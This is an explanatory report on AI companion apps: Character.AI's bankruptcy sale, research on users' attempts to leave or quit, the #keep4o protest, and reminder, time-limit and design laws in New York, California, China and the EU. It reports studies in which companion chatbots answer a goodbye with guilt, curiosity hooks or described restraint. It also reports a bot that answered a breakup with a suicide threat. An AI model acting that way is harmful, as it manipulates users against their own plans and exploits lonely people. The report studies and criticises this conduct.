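| $20 million | Disney's separate bid, mainly for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology |

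The company announced the auction results on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The $24.7 million cash figure comes from The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the deals are worth over $52 million, about a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation.

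As of 5 December the sale was not final. The court had moved its hearing from 3 and 4 December to 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete both deals around the end of the month. Another bidder, Immersive Holdings, would get the app if Smirks and Pangs dropped out.

The main objection to the sale concerns users' conversations. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale, partly because the proposed terms did not restrict what the buyer could do with the data. The company has since said that the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. Adults' chats will transfer with the app so that people can keep chatting with the same characters.

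### Why the failure does not show that engagement is worthless

Going by its 2026 figures, Character.AI lost money on each extra hour a free user spent chatting. Such companies can still have good reason to keep people talking.

Extra use that loses money now can pay for itself later if it leads people to subscribe. At Character.AI, ten more hours a month lost about 6 cents after advertising revenue, while a subscription earned $9.99, so the extra hours would have been worthwhile if they raised a user's chance of subscribing by just over 0.6 percentage points. No published figures show whether they do, but that is a small increase, and the Stanford panel found that heavier users are more likely to stay. Investors also reward growth. In 2025, PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs* calculated that a valuation of $1 billion would be 33 times the company's annual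 revenue. At that multiple, an extra dollar of annual revenue adds $33 to the company's valuation, even if earning it costs more than a dollar.

An hour of use is also getting cheaper to provide. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays monthly computing costs of $13.8 million in 2024, $10 million in 2025 and about $7 million in 2026. Part of the fall may reflect lower use, but the company also moved to cheaper chips and began adapting freely available models instead of building its own. Over 13 months, its monthly advertising income rose fivefold.

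If advertising earns more per hour than computing costs, the heaviest users change from the most expensive to the most profitable. In the illustrative case, a user at 100 hours a month loses the company 70 cents. If computing fell from 3 cents an hour to 1 cent, the same user would earn the company $1.30, while a user at 50 hours would earn it only 80 cents. A company with cheaper computing or a stronger advertising business could reach that point well before Character.AI would have. Bot Mutiny reports Koebler's related point that Meta and Google can use advertising income to subsidise their AI products in the meantime.

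Legal bills and the loss of younger users also contributed to the failure, although Koebler reports that the company said its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems. Demand for companions was growing. Companion apps earned $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier. If income stayed the same, the new owner would need to cut computing costs by only about a quarter for users to cover them.

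## Leaving a companion and losing one

When researchers told characters on Character.AI that they were logging off, about a quarter of the replies tried to keep them talking. On two rival apps, more than half did. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied goodbyes because a person who says goodbye has just announced a plan to leave, and a reply that keeps them chatting may work against it.

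Many people close the app without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chat records and found a farewell in 12% to 23% of conversations. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, and more than half of the longest did, so people who chat for a long time in one sitting are the most likely to receive the app's reply to a farewell.

### How companion apps answer a goodbye

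To audit six apps, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by hand. They judged 59% of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's. They found no manipulative replies from Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation.

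Of the manipulative replies, 34% suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the companion would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss, such as a selfie (16%). In 13%, the character described physically holding the user back or refused to let them go. In 3%, the character carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

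The audit shows that these replies are common even at the start of a relationship, but it does not show that companies wrote them. On Character.AI, for instance, users create the characters, so a clingy reply could come from a character's description. It could also come from a model imitating romantic fiction. Chai Research had trained its chatbot to prolong conversations, yet its app had the lowest rate of the five that produced such replies, so a company's interest in engagement is a poor guide to how often its characters reply this way.

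### Curiosity, anger and enjoyment

To measure how a companion's reply to a goodbye affects users, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion they had built on GPT-4. Each participant then had to send a goodbye and received one of six replies at random. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not mention this beforehand.

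In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on an imaginary app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table includes results from both experiments.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
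| Physical restraint | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The researchers emphasize an increase of up to 14 times in the number of messages, which is so large because people who received a neutral goodbye sent almost none. The largest increase in time was 82 seconds.

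Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which participants replied, and in 75% the participant repeated that they were going. About 43% replied politely, and some comforted the chatbot. But in the group that received the hint, everyone who wrote back showed curiosity about what the chatbot had to say.

Participants also rated how they felt just after Jessie's reply. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed after the hint. Anger helped explain the extra messages after all five replies, but not the extra time, which suggests annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained the effect. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint raised curiosity from 52 to 68 out of 100 after a 15-minute chat, while enjoyment stayed at about 57.

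De Freitas and colleagues conclude that people did not stay for pleasure. But they asked participants whether continuing seemed likely to be fun, not how much they enjoyed the extra minute and a half. The results therefore cannot show that participants, like User C, kept chatting after they had stopped enjoying it. A person may also value satisfying their curiosity without expecting it to be fun.

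The hint is the most attractive tactic for a company, because it kept people longest without making them more inclined to leave the app. Participants rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye but didn't hold it against the app. De Freitas was therefore only partly right when he told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. According to a summary of the research in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), curiosity has less influence on people when they see a manipulative intent, so teaching them to recognise the tactic might help them leave.

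### How close this comes to testing a cue

These experiments come closest to directly testing a cue in a companion chat. The researchers chose the message at random, so people who received the hint had been no more eager to stay than anyone else. They also identified the cue without looking at how long anyone stayed, as a test of the cue-triggered model requires.

However, the researchers chose when participants would leave. They told them that their time was up and made them send the goodbye, so participants who stayed another minute were not breaking a plan of their own. The message they received in reply was also more like a television cliffhanger than a familiar notification. It had not been paired with the product often enough to be a cue in Laibson's sense, since participants had never chatted with Jessie before, and the hint worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after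 fifteen.

The average participant also did not behave like someone in hot mode, using only 98 of the 600 seconds available even after the hint. User A might stay that long to find out what Jessie wanted to say. User B might too, because the immediate answer would outweigh a slightly later bedtime.

Allcott and colleagues' test of whether users would reject a feature in advance can also be applied to these replies. The people who read about the imaginary app were roughly in the position of choosing in advance, and their answers suggest that most would reject pleading and restraint but might accept the hint. A better test would let regular users switch such replies off each morning and record whether they did.

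An extra 82 seconds is small compared with the half hour User B overstays every night. The effect could be larger for a lonely person who has known a character for a year, or smaller for someone who has seen the same trick fifty times. These experiments can't show which, because they tested only single conversations with an unfamiliar character.

### Breaking up with a character

Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had dated an AI companion between the ages of about 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Ten were still in the relationship. Some used companion apps such as Replika and Kindroid, while others dated ChatGPT, Claude or another general-purpose chatbot.

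One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her doubt the decision, but the relationship ended. User A would also leave once the reason for chatting had gone. Another participant wanted to leave Kindroid but went back because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike. Failing to follow through on a plan to leave looks more like the behavior of User B or C.

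In the most disturbing case, a woman tried to break up with a Character.AI boyfriend based on a mentally ill character in a book, and the chatbot responded with a suicide threat. The threat left her afraid to start another AI relationship, so it did not serve the company's interest either. Another woman's AI boyfriend would block her after arguments. Making up quickly used up her free messages, and she then had to pay for more.

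Chen and Hiniker conclude that companions are designed to hold on to their users. Their interviews show that such exchanges happen, but 16 people are too few to show how often, especially since they were recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships. A participant's account also can't show why a model generated a particular reply.

The screen that Character.AI showed to people deleting their accounts is clearer evidence of intent, because it was a fixed part of the product. Shen and colleagues report that it warned users they would lose their characters and chats, along with "the love that we shared". The warning about lost chats is useful, since a careful user should consider that loss before deleting an account. The appeal to shared love adds no information and makes leaving harder for someone who has just decided to leave.

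### What helped people stop

Shen and colleagues sorted their 334 Reddit entries about addictive chatbot use by what the writers used the chatbot for, to learn how people try to stop for good. About two-thirds of the entries fit one of three types.

| Type | Entries | What drew people in | What writers found helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 125 | Escape into stories, contact with admired characters | Writing, drawing, gaming and other hobbies |
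| Companion | 86 | Intimacy, support without judgement | Spending time with people |
| Information-seeking | 13 | Instant answers to any question | Too few entries to tell |

Deleting the app or otherwise breaking the habit was the most common strategy, and it had mixed results for all three types. It was described as helpful in 13 entries and unhelpful in 15. One would expect this from a weak commitment device, since users can reinstall the app soon after deleting it.

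Substitutes seemed to work better for role-players, who found them helpful in 18 of 19 entries. Some wrote the stories themselves or joined role-play groups with other people. This result counts slightly against a strict cue-triggered account of role-play, in which writing about the same characters should trigger a relapse. It fits the rational and present-bias models more easily, because a hobby that offers some of the same pleasure makes the chatbot less valuable. But role-players also described a constant urge to try new story ideas, so a new idea may act as a cue.

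Loneliness was common among people attached to a companion. It could be User A's reason for chatting or the mood that sets off User C's long evenings, and spending more time with friends would help in either case. Shen and colleagues describe one writer who sometimes cried over the hours spent on something imaginary but was too used to it to stop. That account fits a self-control problem better than a considered choice. All four companion users who rated making real connections found it helpful, while all three role-players who rated it found it unhelpful. If the type of use made no difference, a split this clean would happen by chance only once in 35 times. But the researchers compared several strategies across several types, so one result like this is not surprising.

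The information-seekers look most like User B, because each answer arrives immediately and the harm comes later, as neglected work. Some told themselves they were being productive. If they believed it, part of their problem was overestimating the benefits, which better information could correct.

People in the posts opened more conversations or turned to chatbots for more purposes, but they did not show tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more hours. A study that measured only daily time could miss these increases.

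These results are more useful as ideas for trials than as advice. They leave out people who stopped easily and never wrote about it. Someone who quit after taking up cooking is more likely to recommend cooking than someone who took it up and kept chatting. People who found a hobby or new friends may also have been recovering already. A trial could randomly offer heavy users a writing group, a social club or a lock on the app, then compare their use months later.

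### Do some roles carry more risk?

In *Frictionless Love*, a much larger study, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion from 248,830 posts in seven Reddit communities. They also used the model to assign each companion a role and identify signs of behavioural addiction, such as preoccupation, changes in mood, disruption to daily life and failed attempts to quit. The companion was a friend in 36% of the exchanges and a romantic partner in 31%.

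Companions acting as romantic partners were often associated with changes in mood (38%) and strong attachment (15%), but disruption to daily life was most common with those acting as coaches (25%) or guardians (19%). A rule that singled out romantic companions could therefore miss some of the people whose daily lives are disrupted.

This does not mean that coaching is more harmful than romance, because people whose work or relationships are already in trouble have more reason to ask for a coach. The signs are also easy to trigger. In one exchange, a person sent a companion a photo of a burrito and ended up blushing and distracted at work. The researchers count this as two signs of addiction, though a new human relationship often has the same effect. In a check of 40 exchanges, the model's labels for these signs matched human judgement 80% of the time, so many labels could be wrong.

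Most of the signs are also of little help in identifying which economic model applies. User A may chat to improve a bad mood, grow attached to the companion, and could even accept some disruption in return. Failed attempts to quit are more informative, since they suggest a gap between plan and behaviour. None of the roles corresponds neatly to one model, and the same companion may be a coach and a partner at different times of day.

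### The removal of GPT-4o

Sometimes the company ends the relationship. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o as an option for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT in 2026.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a companion, 13% described its usefulness for work, and 6% did both. The protest was therefore partly about losing a tool that people had learned to use well. One user described GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and complained of losing it without notice.

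The posts came from only 381 accounts, which averaged nearly four posts each. They vividly describe what committed protesters felt, but they can't be used to estimate how many ChatGPT users felt the same.

Lai also found that demands for rights or a say in the decision appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. Among the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced", the share was 52%. Expressions of grief showed no similar pattern. Some overlap is unsurprising, since complaints about choice and demands for rights are close in meaning. Still, the result suggests that keeping an old model available for a while might calm some of the anger, even if it only postpones the grief.

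Replika users had reacted similarly in 2023, when the app removed erotic role-play. Lai describes earlier research in which users spoke of the change as their companion's death, although the app was still running. When another companion app, Soulmate, shut down, some users tried to recreate their characters elsewhere. Few #keep4o posts discussed moving to another service. Many of these users seemed to see their companion as inseparable from the model, and one wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

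### Preparing for a loss

A companion's announced retirement is a natural test of whether users look ahead. On the last night, there are no later chats for User A's habit to improve, so nothing offsets the 1.25 of harm from each hour. A should therefore stop when 2 − x equals 1.25, which is after 45 minutes, half the usual time.

Real users might do the opposite for good reasons. Some would spend extra hours saying goodbye or saving old chats because they value a last conversation for its own sake. Others would start moving to a new model early, so a fall in GPT-4o use could reflect switching. Researchers would need daily records of each person's use of every chatbot, from before the announcement until well after the retirement.

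The August 2025 removal does not allow this test because users had no time to prepare. Lai's evidence also consists only of posts, which do not show whether anyone chatted more, cut back or switched. For example, someone who wrote that they might as well get used to Gemini may never have used it.

### Grief and withdrawal

People who lost GPT-4o wrote about crying and losing a friend. User A, who has no self-control problem, would grieve too, so this distress is not necessarily withdrawal or a sign of addiction. Shen and colleagues coded negative feelings at being unable to use a chatbot as withdrawal, a definition that would also include ordinary grief. They found such feelings in 38 of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms.

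One difference between withdrawal and grief is whether a substitute brings relief. Nicotine gum eases a smoker's craving because the body needs nicotine, not a particular brand. If #keep4o protesters had mainly missed chatting, GPT-5 should have helped, since it was available in the same window. Many rejected it because it was not the companion they knew. This looks more like grief, although GPT-5's colder manner may also have made it a poor substitute. Two of the writers in Shen and colleagues' study dreamed of using a chatbot while they were trying to cut down, and one woke up believing that they had relapsed. Their experience is closer to withdrawal because they had chosen to cut down.

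The intensity of a person's distress does not show whether the loss was bad for them overall. The naive user in O'Donoghue and Rabin's example never quits, although stopping would reduce their welfare by 12 and carrying on reduces it by 20 after discounting. If the company withdrew the product, that user would suffer badly for a month but still end up better off by 8. User A might write an equally desperate post and be permanently worse off.

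People's preferences after the distress has passed are more revealing. Researchers could offer former users the old model again several months later. User A would accept, but the naive user in the example would decline, because by then the breakup is over and the habit has gone, so another month with the character is worth little. OpenAI restored GPT-4o too quickly in 2025 for anyone to test this, but the 2026 retirement lasted long enough for the test to be worthwhile.

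## Break reminders and time limits in New York, California and China

New York, California and China let adults chat with AI companions for as long as they like, but require companies to show some or all users a message during long sessions. The laws differ in who sees the message, when it appears and what it must state.

| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 5 November 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 15 July 2026 |
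| Who gets timed reminders | All users | Users the company knows are minors | All users, on the most natural reading |
| When | At the start of a chat, then every three hours | Every three hours | Every two hours |
| Message | The companion is not human | Take a break; the companion is not human | Watch how long you use the service |
| Required response to signs of dependence | None | None | A prominent message that the content comes from AI |
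| Main penalty | Up to $15,000 a day | Damages of at least $1,000 per violation | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan, or closure |

### New York and California

New York's reminder rule is a single sentence in the New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025). The notice at the start of a chat need not appear more than once a day, and neither it nor the three-hour notice has to mention the time. Fenwick's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* explains that companies must also try to detect talk of suicide or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Any fines go to a suicide prevention fund, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

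California's Senate Bill 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) also requires a suicide-prevention protocol for all users. Adults see a notice that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. Minors receive break reminders "by default", which seems to allow a setting that turns them off. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

Earlier versions of the bill were stricter. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes one that required reminders for every user at the start of a chat and every three hours, as well as reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging people to use them more. Both requirements were still in the bill when it reached the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, where technology trade groups opposed it. The final law omits the second requirement and limits the timed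 reminders to minors.

### China's rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued rules on humanlike interactive AI in April 2026. The rules require a reminder every two hours, and their wording suggests that all users should get it. In the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), this duty and the duty to respond to signs of excessive dependence are in separate sentences. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead interprets the reminder as applying only to users who show such signs.

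The final reminder is milder than the one first proposed. In the draft covered by Caixin's *China Proposes Rules on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025), the two-hour message told users to take a break, but the final version only reminds them to watch their time.

The rules for minors are much stricter. Companies may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative, and they need a guardian's consent to offer other humanlike services to children under 14. They must also provide a minors' mode with a choice of time limits, and let parents see how much a child uses the service, block characters and restrict spending. The rules require companies to make time limits available but not to impose them, although Caixin's *China's First AI Companion Rules to Curb Addiction, Protect Minors* (2026) says the rules mandate screen-time limits.

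Another article requires the service to stop promptly when a user asks to exit by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword, and forbids it from keeping the conversation going. De Freitas and colleagues found that companion apps often respond to a goodbye by trying to prolong the chat, and of the three laws, only this one addresses that moment. It is unclear whether an ordinary goodbye, such as "It's time for me to head out", counts as a request to exit.

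China's fines are small. If nobody's life or health has suffered, a company can pay at most 100,000 yuan, or about $15,000. New York can seek that much for a single day. An order to stop offering the service is probably a more serious threat than the fine.

### When an assistant counts as a companion

The exemptions for general-purpose assistants matter because most people who turn to AI for company use products like ChatGPT. New York exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*. California exempts a chatbot only if people use it solely for such purposes. The same assistant could therefore be exempt in New York and covered in California. China exempts work assistants if they involve no sustained emotional interaction, so an assistant could lose its exemption by adding characters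 that users get to know.

A system counts as a companion under New York's law only if it meets every condition in the definition, so a company could avoid the law by removing a single feature, such as unprompted questions about emotions. If those questions lead people to chat longer, removing them might reduce overuse more than the required notice would.

### Who would ever see a three-hour reminder

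Users A and B each chat for 1.5 hours every evening, so neither would see a reminder that appears after three hours. User C chats for three hours one evening in four, and on those evenings the reminder appears just as C is leaving. All three users see New York's opening notice, but it doesn't mention time.

China's two-hour reminder also misses A and B, but it reaches C with an hour to go. Suppose a reminder persuades C to leave half the time. Leaving after two hours raises the value of the evening from −1.5 to zero, so the reminder would gain C an average of about 0.19 a night. A reminder after one hour would gain C 0.25, and one after three hours would gain nothing.

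Character.AI's users average 120 minutes a day. Someone who spent all of that time in one sitting would still stop an hour before the three-hour reminder that New York and California each require.

Neither American law defines what counts as a continuing chat. The law firm ZwillGen reads California's rule as requiring a reminder after three hours of continuous use. On that reading, a teenager who chats for two hours before dinner and two and a half hours after it might not get one. A reminder based on total daily use would cover this case. Companies can already do this, since three hours is the longest interval allowed, but they have no legal incentive to.

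### What a reminder changes in each model

User A already knows how much harm an hour of chat does, so a reminder adds nothing unless A has lost track of time. Suppose A intends to leave after 1.5 hours but doesn't notice the time and stays for 2.5. A loses 0.5 by staying the extra hour. A message after two hours would reduce that loss by 0.375 if A left at once. None of the three models includes losing track of time, but it is probably the best argument for time reminders. People absorbed in a story may lose track of time often.

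User B knows that the planned hour is over, so B closes the pop-up with one tap and continues. A short compulsory pause could change B's decision, as it could with a self-set limit, but none of the three laws requires one.

A naive B might benefit from a different message. If the app told B that they had planned to stop after an hour on each of the last 30 evenings but had stayed longer on 28 of them, B might conclude that the plan won't work without help and set a limit. The app would have to ask people about their plans, which no law requires.

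User C ignores the reminder when in hot mode. To help, a pause would have to come early in the evening and last longer than the urge. The reminder is also a plain line of text, so it is unlikely to work as one of Bernheim and Rangel's vivid counter-cues.

Xin, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about the American laws in *Are We Still Rational Actors?* They argue that disclosure relies on users weighing information and acting on it, while companions gradually weaken people's ability to decide for themselves. They call for "protective friction", design that slows users down. This suits B and may suit C. Their argument is less convincing as a description of everybody, since A's decisions are sound, but a two-minute pause would inconvenience A very little.

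### Telling people that the companion is not human

Supporters of New York's law expect its notice to weaken attachment. Alex Bores, a member of the state assembly, told Gothamist that people can know they are talking to an AI and still start treating it as human, and that the reminder interrupts this process (*NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*). The governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, lists the notices under the heading "Interrupt extended use". Lawyers in China make a stronger claim in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), writing that dependence becomes significantly less likely when users clearly know they are talking to a machine.

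None of them cites evidence for this, and the available evidence is against it. People confided in ELIZA in the 1960s. Many participants in month-long chatbot trials were sad when the conversations ended, even though they knew what they were talking to, and users of GPT-4o grieved for a companion they knew to be an AI model. Xin and colleagues themselves write that users mistake a companion's replies for genuine care even though they know it isn't conscious.

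Some people choose a chatbot because it is not a person. Like some participants in Shi and colleagues' experiments, they expect a human listener to judge them. The notice that the chatbot is not human reminds these users of one reason they chose it.

The notice might also do harm. Someone who opened the app because nobody else was awake could read it as confirmation that they are alone. New York's notice appears on a fixed schedule, so it could interrupt a conversation about a bereavement. This harm is plausible, but no published trial appears to have randomly assigned lonely companion users to see such notices or not, so nobody knows how common or serious it is.

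Even if the notices reduced use, they might not help. Suppose they make chatting less comforting, so that each hour is worth 0.1 less throughout the evening. A and B would both leave six minutes earlier. A would lose about 0.15 a night. B would lose about 0.1, because the lost comfort would outweigh the benefit of leaving sooner. A charge of 0.1 an hour, refunded as a lump sum, would also shorten B's evening by six minutes but leave B about 0.05 better off.

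Telling users that they are talking to an AI is valuable in itself if they believe a person is typing the replies. California's rule for adults covers these users without requiring repeated notices for everyone else.

Companies could test the reminders with little extra work because they have to send them anyway. They could randomise how early the message appears and, where the law allows, whether it mentions the time, then record how long people stay afterwards. They would also have to ask whether people had meant to stay longer, since a reminder could shorten a session by making it less enjoyable.

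### Default limits and compulsory ones

A time limit is stricter than a reminder because it ends the session. An optional limit applies only if the user switches it on, a default limit applies until the user changes it, and a compulsory limit applies whether or not the user wants it.

A default limit of one hour that anyone can lift with a tap would not help any of the three users. If requests for more time take effect only the next day, A can ask once for 1.5 hours and lose nothing after the first evening, while B and C keep to an hour. Unlike an optional limit, the default also covers a naive B, who would see no reason to change it.

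Limits should still be easy to tighten. A change that allows more use should wait until the next day, but one that allows less should start at once. Then if C angrily removes tomorrow's limit at midnight, C can restore it at breakfast and have it apply that evening.

A compulsory one-hour cap would make B better off by 0.125 a night and C by 0.5, but A worse off by 0.125. If there are as many B's as C's, the cap does more harm than good when there are more than five A's for each B. With the default, the only A's who lose are those who never get round to changing it. If one in ten A's never do, the default does more good than harm as long as there are fewer than 50 A's for each B. Nobody knows the real proportions, which is a good reason to prefer the default for adults.

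A weakness of the default is that someone with a good reason to stay longer on a particular night, such as a person whose father has just died, cannot ask for extra time a day in advance. A short wait, like those in Allcott and colleagues' social media experiment, would let that person continue, but it could also let C continue.

Compulsory time limits are easier to justify for children, but China's minors' mode does not require them. Companies must offer limits in this mode, but the rules do not specify who controls them. A limit that only a parent can lift works even when the child is in hot mode, but one that the child can lift is no better than a reminder. California sets no time limit for minors. Its duty to send reminders depends on whether the company knows the user is a minor, so a teenager who registers as an adult may not get them.

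### What has happened since the laws took effect

No published figures appear to show whether any of these reminders has changed how long people chat. California will not provide such figures soon, because the annual reports that companies must send the state from July 2027 can by law cover only crisis referrals and suicide protocols. Companies in China must cover how long people use their services in the safety assessments they give to regulators, but the rules don't require anyone to publish the results.

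The clearest effect so far is that large Chinese companies have withdrawn some of their companions. Tencent removed user-built characters from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June 2026, according to *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard). *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reports that ByteDance scheduled a similar removal for 15 July on Doubao, the country's most popular chatbot, and that Alibaba chose 10 July to remove humanlike and user-built characters from Qwen. Qwen's users had six days' notice before losing access to their old conversations.

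The rules did not require this, since adults may still have virtual partners. But characters are a side feature of a general-purpose assistant, and removing them may be simpler than assessing and monitoring them. A law that only requires reminders can therefore act as a ban for some users. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026) notes that Doubao directed people to a separate companion app, so some of the chatting may have moved elsewhere rather than stopped.

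Chen Liang, the dean of a Chinese law school, predicted in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026) that the rules would make companies stop pursuing "high user stickiness" and develop healthier kinds of interaction. That may still happen in dedicated companion apps, but the companies behind the big assistants first responded by leaving the market.

Doubao's users learned 12 days in advance that their characters would disappear, so researchers could use ByteDance's daily records to study how people prepare for a loss. The removal of GPT-4o was too sudden for such a study.

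Authorities have also removed companions directly. Maynard reports that Shanghai's internet regulator said it had deleted more than 14,000 user-built chatbots in a campaign against non-compliant AI services. The figure shows that officials are active, but not that any of those chatbots caused overuse.

### Objections from privacy, free speech and isolated adults

China's requirement that companies respond to dependence raises the strongest privacy objection. To find dependent users, a company has to analyse what may be their most intimate conversations. The draft rules would have made companies assess users' emotional states and levels of dependence, which The Decoder's *China proposes rules to combat AI companion addiction* described as a new layer of psychological monitoring. The final rules no longer explicitly require that assessment, but companies must still respond to the signs they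 find and be able to warn users about excessive dependence.

This monitoring does not seem worthwhile. Usage records cannot distinguish a contented A from B or C, so the company will flag some people who have no problem. When it does find a dependent user, the only specific response required is to tell them again that the content comes from AI, which they almost certainly know. Timed reminders and self-set limits need only a clock, so they are better tools if regulators want to help dependent people without reading their conversations.

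董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that China's rules use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people and should consider their mental state. This could protect a severely depressed 30-year-old whom the current categories miss. But it would also give companion makers a reason to keep something close to a psychiatric record, so letting users declare their condition voluntarily would be safer than inferring it from their chats.

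The free speech objection arises mainly in the United States, where a required notice makes a company say something it would not have chosen to say. American courts tend to accept short factual disclosures by businesses more readily than restrictions on what people may say or read. The statement that a companion is not human is factual, but advice to take a break is closer to an opinion. A compulsory cap on adults' conversations would be even harder to defend. A limit that users can change largely avoids the problem because they still decide how much to talk.

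Isolated adults could lose the most from badly designed rules. Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that some users felt an "emotional void" after China's rules took effect in July. Grief alone doesn't prove that these users are worse off in the long run, but User A would be worse off by 1.125 for every evening without a companion.

One reply is that the Chinese rules explicitly encourage companions for elderly people and others who need support, so the government did not intend to leave them with nothing. But that does little for someone whose companion is already gone. A more practical protection would be to give users several months' notice and a way to move their character and chat history to another service. China's rules already require companies to let people copy their chats and to announce closures in advance where possible,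 but they set no minimum notice period.

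## Bans on dependency-forming design and liability in court

A companion chatbot can show every reminder the law requires and still urge a child to stay. The European Commission and New York's legislature have therefore turned to rules against design features that could make children emotionally dependent on a chatbot. American families have also sued companies for harm they blame on such features.

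### What the EU KIDS Act would require

The European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act on 17 September 2026. Its best-known part would stop children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social media and video platforms. The Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* presents this as a single age limit to replace differing national rules. Article 14 covers AI companions and general-purpose chatbots that minors can use. According to Roeingh's *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (2026), providers would have to avoid features and behaviour that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies".

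Both kinds of chatbot would have the same duties, which is sensible because most people who turn to AI for company use general-purpose products. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Providers would have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, but micro and small businesses would be exempt from the monitoring. That exemption is hard to justify, because the harm may take months to appear and a company's size is a poor guide to how many children it reaches. Character.AI had 12 million monthly users and 86 staff.

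Under the EU's proposed Kids Act, a chatbot inside a social network or game would not be allowed to turn on automatically or take a prominent place on the screen. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*, summarises the Act as switching off AI chatbots for minors. That is too broad, because even children under 13 could use companions through tools their parents control.

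Those tools may not protect them much. *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) describes a June 2026 YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17 and 1,138 parents. About 40% of the 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but the figure based on parents' answers was 26%. Only 32% of parents felt they had enough support to help their children with it.

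The proposal is not yet law. Public feedback closed on 26 November, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on EU KIDS Act* says a summary of the responses will go to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Smalley (2026), in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*, notes that the proposal needs the support of both. Parliament may want stricter rules for companions. Its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs* describes an earlier position that applied the minimum age of 16 to AI companions as well, but allowed access from 13 with parental consent.

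### New York's list of features

New York already has such a law, S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. According to Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, it restricts twelve categories of companion features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and the reuse of something a child confided earlier. The sponsor's memo describes chatbots that act sad when a young user leaves, one of the farewell tactics De Freitas and colleagues found in companion apps.

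A list of banned behaviours is easier to follow than the EU's general test, because a company can check whether its chatbot claims to have feelings without predicting the effect on a child. But a list can also cover harmless behaviour and miss new tactics. For example, a ban on personal opinions would cover a chatbot telling a child which of two books it prefers, which would harm few children.

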